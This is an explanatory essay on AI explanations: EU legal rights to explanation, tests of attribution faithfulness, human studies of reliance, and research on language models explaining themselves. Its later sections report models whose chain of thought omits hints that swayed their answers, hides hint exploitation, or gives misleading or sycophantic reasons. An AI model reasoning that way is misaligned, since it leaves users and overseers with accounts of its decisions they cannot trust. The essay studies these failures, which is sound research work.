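Legal scholars were interested in counterfactuals before any court ruled on them. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues say that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases had different outcomes. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation, and suggested that companies could provide counterfactuals anyway.

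The EU's highest court has since found such a right in the GDPR. The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain personal data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

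In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision came about and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough.

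The judges also said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The judgment therefore allows a counterfactual explanation but does not require one. A single counterfactual might not meet the judgment's other requirements, since an applicant who learns that having no arrears would have changed the decision does not learn that the lender also used income. The judgment also does not require companies to recommend changes that will still work after the model is retrained.

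Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that a company making this argument must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides. They rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would put a trade secret at risk.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, with some exceptions. A person can demand an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention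 counterfactuals.

The leasing industry federation Leaseurope notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the research programme AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The GDPR's right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 could help someone whose application a loan officer refused after consulting a score.

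A consumer guide from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 appears to keep that date but delays the rules the article depends on. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. People will probably not be able to use the new right before then.

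## How accurate the explanations are and whether they help people

A right to an explanation helps people only if the explanation is accurate and they can use it. Researchers therefore test whether explanations are faithful to the model, and run studies with people to see whether the explanations help them.

### Tests of faithfulness

The most common test of an explanation is feature deletion. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe masking the features that the explanation ranks as important and checking that the model's score drops. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in order of importance, which should make the score climb quickly.

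Take the loan applicant with a high income, a clean record and P = 1, who scores 90, and let "removed" mean set to 0. Three rankings of the features give these scores, step by step:

| Order of importance | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Income, clean record, postcode | 90, 50, 40, 40 | 40, 60, 90, 90 |
| Clean record, income, postcode | 90, 60, 40, 40 | 40, 50, 90, 90 |
| Postcode, income, clean record | 90, 90, 50, 40 | 40, 40, 60, 90 |

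Both tests score the first ranking slightly above the second and the third far below both, which is reasonable. But a deletion test can fail when either of two features is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose a different lender refuses anyone who has either arrears or a court judgment for debt, and an applicant has both. Deleting the arrears changes nothing, because the judgment still leads to a refusal, so a correct explanation looks wrong at the first step. An insertion test avoids this mistake because adding the arrears to a clean file leads to a refusal.

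Both tests have the extrapolation problem of permutation importance. The score may drop because the input is strange, such as a review with half its words missing, rather than because the missing words mattered. Retraining the model without the top-ranked features avoids this problem. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people who use outside tools often can't access the model, let alone retrain it. Fisher and colleagues' objection to retraining also applies, since the test examines a different model from the one explained.

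Researchers can also test a method on a model whose rule they already know, as Hooker and Mentch did with their ten-feature formula. Krishna and colleagues point out that for most real models, nobody has a known correct explanation to compare against. Even with a known rule, such as the loan formula, researchers can reject an explanation that lists the postcode as a feature the model uses, but they can't tell which of LIME's answers at different kernel widths is better. And even if a method does well on known models, a developer can still build a model that makes it produce misleading explanations.

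### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about how they use explanations. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had two explanations of the same loan refusal that differed on whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

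All but one of the 25 thought that the sizes of the numbers from different methods could not be compared. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The last column applies them to the two contradictory LIME runs on the loan model, which gave income, clean record and postcode 30, 20 and 10 points in one run and 40, 30 and −20 in the other:

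| Measure | What it calculates | The two LIME runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include in the same position | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 2/3 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings of chosen features | 1 |
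| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 1 |

Here k is 3, and the rankings ignore signs. Four of the six measures do not detect the contradiction over the postcode. Agreement also depends on k. Shapley values from independent removal rank income first, while those from conditional removal rank the clean record first, so their feature agreement is 0 when k = 1.

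Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use the slope of the model's output and so need access to its internals. They took enough samples for each explanation to settle, which means that LIME's variation between runs can't account for much of the disagreement. The results varied with the kind of data:

- For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 features.
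- For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top image patches. But when two of the slope-based methods ranked single pixels, the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for individual defendants. In 68% of their answers, they said the two mostly or completely disagreed. They often chose between them for reasons that had little to do with the case. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data. Another 32% were that one explanation matched intuition better, which favours explanations that confirm what people already believe.

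Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no method for resolving disagreements in everyday work. That figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring something such as fidelity.

Even when both explanations are correct, there is a danger that users will pick whichever they like. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that adjusts how much they agree. This may help if it makes the model easier to describe, but two methods can also agree and both be wrong.

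### What an attribution cannot show

People also draw conclusions that an attribution doesn't support. Someone who reads that income added 10 points to a score will probably assume that earning more would raise it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for flexible models this inference can be no better than guessing.

Three new lenders that look only at income show why. Each of the five incomes is equally common, and the applicant earns £50,000:

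| Lender | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 | £60,000 | Average score | Income's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 | +10 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 60 | +10 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 | +10 |

SHAP gives the same explanation for all three lenders, but a rise to £60,000 would add 10 points at lender A, subtract 10 at lender B and change nothing at lender C.

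The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. One is completeness, which requires the shares to add up to the whole difference from the baseline, as in Shapley's efficiency condition.

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from the baseline to the case.

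The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple bent line outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible.

Now suppose that a user wants to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any decision rule that uses only the attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that:

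specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A perfect test would score 2, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the case and any attribution value, the class contains a model with both. So there are always models like lenders A and B, which have the same attribution but differ in the respect the user cares about.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that attributions can also mislead on ordinary models, not only in the worst case. First, in a simple family of one-feature models, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of the models for a range of baselines. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature.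 SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and the model's slope sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

People already base decisions on this kind of inference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility rules had no effect on the overall survival comparison.

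Some narrower conclusions still hold despite the theorem. For example, "This income puts the score 10 points above average" is true of all three lenders. In a linear model, most attribution methods correctly show how the output responds to each feature. A model's slope also reliably predicts the effect of small enough changes.

For larger changes, a user can query the model directly. A single query at £60,000 distinguishes the three lenders. In general, if a real effect must show up in at least a share q of the range tested, then n random queries detect it with probability:

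1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 10%, 22 queries are enough to detect the effect 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of queries needed grows quickly when features have to change together. In an example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. The theorem doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations because they already work by querying.

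*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, even for very simple functions, separate numbers for each feature can't represent the model correctly when the features include one correlated group. It also shows that attributions to whole groups of features can succeed, which supports SPEX's move from single features to combinations.

### Readable models instead of explanations

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, such as those in criminal justice and medicine, people should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. As Hase and Bansal summarise her objection, an after-the-fact explanation is an approximation and may mislead. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, as the TREPAN trees were, and the person affected can't tell whether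 it is wrong in their case.

A readable model can let people find and remove dangerous patterns. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained one to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and its curves showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, probably because asthma patients received prompt and aggressive treatment. A hospital that relied on the model could have sent such patients home. Doctors could see the pattern and remove it, but a black box could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

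The case for black boxes that Ribeiro and colleagues made from accuracy and flexibility is weakest for tables with a few meaningful features. The test accuracies of the models in Krishna and colleagues' study illustrate this:

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's risk category | 84% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Applicant's credit risk | 74% | 75% | 69% | 70% |

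Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, is the most readable of the four models, and none of the others clearly beat it. The credit figures come from only 200 test cases, so a gap of a few points means little. Krishna and colleagues were studying explanations, not seeking the most accurate model, and more careful tuning might have helped the complex ones. Still, a lender with data like these would need evidence that a black box was worth the loss of readability.

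### Small gains in decisions

Whether explanations help people decide is a separate matter, and the newest synthesis finds a small effect at best. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments on classification tasks. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The effect is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

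| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If individual scores typically vary by 10 percentage points, advice with explanations raises accuracy about 5 points above unaided accuracy, but only about 1 point above accuracy with advice alone. Even 1 point may be too high, because the standardized effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with the lowest. Attributions did slightly better (0.11) than examples (0.07) or counterfactuals (−0.02), but these differences were not significant either.

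The average combines tasks on which explanations do very different things. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation:

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
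| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. In a second experiment, with 100 people in five groups, those who saw an AI's answers, which were 60% correct, solved between 53.5% and 60.5% of the puzzles, compared with 24.6% for people working alone. Again, adding a written explanation or a heatmap of the influential parts of the picture did not help people significantly more than showing the AI's answer alone.

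The result was different for verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). Four groups of 20 people saw the answers of an AI that was again right 60% of the time:

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
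| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone. These explanations are arguments about the question, so a reader can check them against the text, which is hard with a heatmap. They may have helped even if they didn't describe how the model reached its answer. The groups were small, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

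*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests another reason for the differences between tasks. An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives people information they lack. In a re-analysis of two earlier experiments, all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people spot deceptive texts. The explanations hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that people couldn't already see.

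### Accepting wrong advice

Earlier studies had seemed more encouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected several that reported better decisions with explanations, and noticed that the AI alone would have done better still:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
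| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them accept more of its advice raises their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions. In every condition, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

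This tendency to accept wrong advice is called over-reliance. Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce it by also explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found over-reliance in a face-matching experiment with a simpler kind of extra information, the AI's rating of how similar two faces were. People who saw the rating relied on the AI more but got little better at rejecting its mistakes.

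Readable models don't remove the problem. The house-price figures come from experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others published in 2021. Krishna and colleagues cite these experiments for the finding that supposedly interpretable models can make people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. Rudin's argument shows that an expert can find an error in a readable model, as with asthma and pneumonia, but not that a busy user will.

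People may do better if they learn when the AI tends to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They separated the studies by whether people got feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each case. With both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to beat the better of the two, by 0.30 on a scale like Haag's, but with explanations and no feedback it fell short by 0.31.

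The first of these estimates is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared the same task with and without it, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback is also hard to provide in some areas where people most want explanations. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

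### Predicting what the model will do

A more modest aim is for people to understand the model well enough to predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal tested this more strictly than the experiment with anchors, which let students answer "I don't know". Their participants had to answer every question, and the questions covered different cases from the ones explained, so an explanation could not give the answer away. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so participants could not succeed by simply giving the true answer. Everyone also took the test before seeing any explanations.

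The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave more than 2,100 answers about two neural networks, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted incomes from census data. Before seeing explanations, they were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on incomes. Explanations changed this by the following number of percentage points:

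| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Most similar typical case | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Steps to a different prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.014. Even this result needs some caution, because if none of the explanations worked, at least one of ten independent comparisons would have a p-value this low about 13% of the time. In a separate breakdown by type of question, similar typical cases improved people's predictions by 9.5 points when they were asked how the model would respond to an altered input.

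Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings didn't predict which explanations helped them with altered inputs. The combined explanation was among the most highly rated, yet it brought no clear gain. Users' ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it.

### Where explanations are worth using

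The best evidence that explanations help people comes from debugging, where a developer looks for faults in a model. LIME showed that one classifier relied on the snow behind the wolves and another on meaningless words in the newsgroup messages, and a readable model revealed the asthma pattern. In each case the fault was large, and a person with relevant knowledge could recognise it. The developer could also confirm it by changing the input, checking the data or retraining the model.

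That confirmation matters because explanation tools alone don't make people good at debugging. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others, which found that data scientists often misunderstood the tools and couldn't use them effectively to find faults. If an attribution credits the postcode, that is a good reason to resubmit some applications with different postcodes, though an attribution of zero doesn't justify skipping the check.

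Scientists can similarly use explanations as a source of hypotheses. Allen and colleagues recommend testing these hypotheses on data held back from the original analysis and checking whether they still hold after small changes to the data or the model. They note that researchers rarely do this, partly because explanations are harder to validate than predictions.

There is some evidence that explanations can teach experts when to hand a decision to an AI. In the two experiments of *Knowing (not) to know*, experts made repeated predictions for money and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who had first received explanations of how the AI made its predictions had better-calibrated confidence. Giving explanations beforehand differs from attaching one to every decision, and it fits Berger and colleagues' view that explanations work best when people have a chance to learn.

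The evidence for using explanations to tell applicants what to change is weak, unless someone has run the model on the change. The evidence that explanations help a human supervisor decide when to overrule an AI is also weak. Even the most successful group in Cohen and colleagues' experiments left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

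## When a language model explains itself

Outside tools such as SPEX explain a language model by changing its input, but anyone can also ask the model why it gave an answer. If a lender asks why the model refused a loan application and it replies that the applicant has arrears, that reply is a self-explanation. It needs no extra software, it is in plain language, and the applicant can ask follow-up questions.

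The same system produces both the decision and the explanation, and nothing forces the two to agree. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything before it, so it produces its reason for the refusal from a transcript that already includes the refusal. Unlike MYCIN, it has no rule to replay. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that training data include demonstrations of introspection, which a model can imitate whether or not it has access to its own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the explanation can change from one run to the next, and that a model may give a misleading reason because it tends to agree with the user.

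The timing of the explanation also matters. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't do. But a chain of thought can still leave out something important, because the answer can also depend directly on the prompt. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and others cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

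### Planting a hint

Nobody knows the true cause of most of a language model's answers, so researchers often supply one themselves. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
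4. Check whether the model's account mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the remaining cases in which it does.

Turpin and others made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was the first option. Models followed the pattern, but their explanations generally gave other reasons for the choice.

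In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and others gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. According to Young's summary, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

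Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, some released in early 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. He then measured faithfulness in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

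| Model | Rate according to Claude | Rate according to keywords and panel | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
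| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |
| All cases | 69.7% | 82.6% | +12.9 |

These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in the later one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted a broader range of mentions, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Changing only the judge moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

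How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Claude judged that they mentioned a supposed leak of the answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that the model itself had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model can therefore mention hints often on average and still almost never mention particular influences in its reasoning.

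All these rates concern the reasoning, but users often see only the final answer. A rougher keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that models suppress the information. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask for reasons.

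The basic test also has a loophole, because a model that blamed every hint, whether or not it mattered, would get a perfect score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, close it by having a second model read the reasoning and judge whether the hint changed the answer. They score the result as:

√(share of influential hints detected × share of harmless hints cleared)

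Reasoning that blamed every hint would clear none of the harmless ones, so it would score 0.

More basically, the test only works on models that fall for hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that models fall for hints less often as they improve, which leaves fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

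*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hint, although less often in models trained to reason at length. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, with a different line of reasoning each time.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if reading it helps an observer better predict the model's answers to similar questions. This definition doesn't require hints. For example, if a model says it refused a loan because of the applicant's arrears, an observer should be able to predict its decision on a similar application without arrears. Hase and Bansal applied the same standard to LIME and anchors, and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied it to language models.

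An observer can often guess correctly without any explanation, so Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 80% of decisions without the explanation and 87% with it, the gain is 0.07 / 0.20, or 35%. A perfectly faithful explanation would score 100%, and a misleading one would score below zero.

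Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered questions about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted the model's answer to a similar real case that differed in at most two features. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which reduced the number of wrong predictions by 11% to 37%.

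Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question in the same way. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 77.8%. Its explanations produced a gain of 35.6%. The gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% on diabetes cases and only 6% on moral dilemmas.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Most misleading explanations didn't conceal a social bias, as this one did. In the income data,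 misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed between the two cases, but not when race, sex or age did.

No single percentage measures how often current models explain themselves faithfully. In Young's tests with planted hints, the average was about 70% faithful, but it varied widely between models and kinds of hint. In the study of ordinary cases, explanations from all 18 models helped predict the model's behavior on average, but none made it close to fully predictable. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies.

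### Self-explanations compared with outside ones

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used the same kind of test to compare self-explanations with attributions. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The attributions came from a tool that altered the passage to find the sentence or word with the most influence, and a template turned the result into a sentence. This table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

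| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Attribution to a sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Reason given after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution to a word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Reasoning given before the answer did best, but reasons given afterwards did much worse than attributions that named the most influential sentence. Rewriting these attributions in more fluent English removed most of their benefit.

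The figures for reasoning reflect both its faithfulness and the information it gives about the passage. When GPT-5 mini read Llama's reasoning, its predictions improved by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Much of the benefit therefore came from information that would help predict any model.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared language models' own attributions and counterfactuals with those from outside methods. The models' task was to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, which is called entity resolution. The outside attributions were significantly more faithful, and the outside counterfactuals were more often valid. Outside methods have a natural advantage because they get their results by changing the input and running the model.

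Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses attribution methods, including a variant of LIME, to find which words influenced a model's answer and which influenced its explanation. If the two sets differ, the model probably based its explanation on different evidence than its answer.

But outside tools don't always help. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from ordinary conversations and investigated it by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled it. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict the effect of such edits. Three tools that read a model's internal activity, and so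 aren't model-agnostic, did not make Claude's predictions any better than when it read only the conversation.

### Whether models have special access to themselves

A self-explanation would have a clear advantage over an outside one if a model could draw on information about itself that no observer has. Researchers call this privileged access. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for it by asking models to predict their own behaviour. In a typical question, the model has to give the second letter of what it would write to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

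Binder and colleagues trained one model on many examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same examples. If the first model had no privileged access to information about itself, both should predict its behaviour about equally well. But on new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted it with 36.6%, so the better predictor was not simply the stronger model. Training on more examples did not close the gap. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

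The advantage was limited to short, simple outputs. Models could not predict the length of their answers or the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or an "Are you sure?" would change their answer, a question that matters more for explanations. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

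*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model might predict itself better than another model can, without any introspection, because the two differ in their training data or in how they learn. Other tests found no special access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged the setting that controls how random their output is no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same text. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

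Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for self-explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and across the five families the loss was between 1.7 and 4.3 points. Another model's explanations could therefore have provided most of the gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

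### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey tested introspection more directly by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To isolate a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words:

concept = h(dust) − average of h(other words)

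He then asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about, and added a multiple of this list to its activations while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injection and named the right concept. It also had to report the injection before naming the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output.

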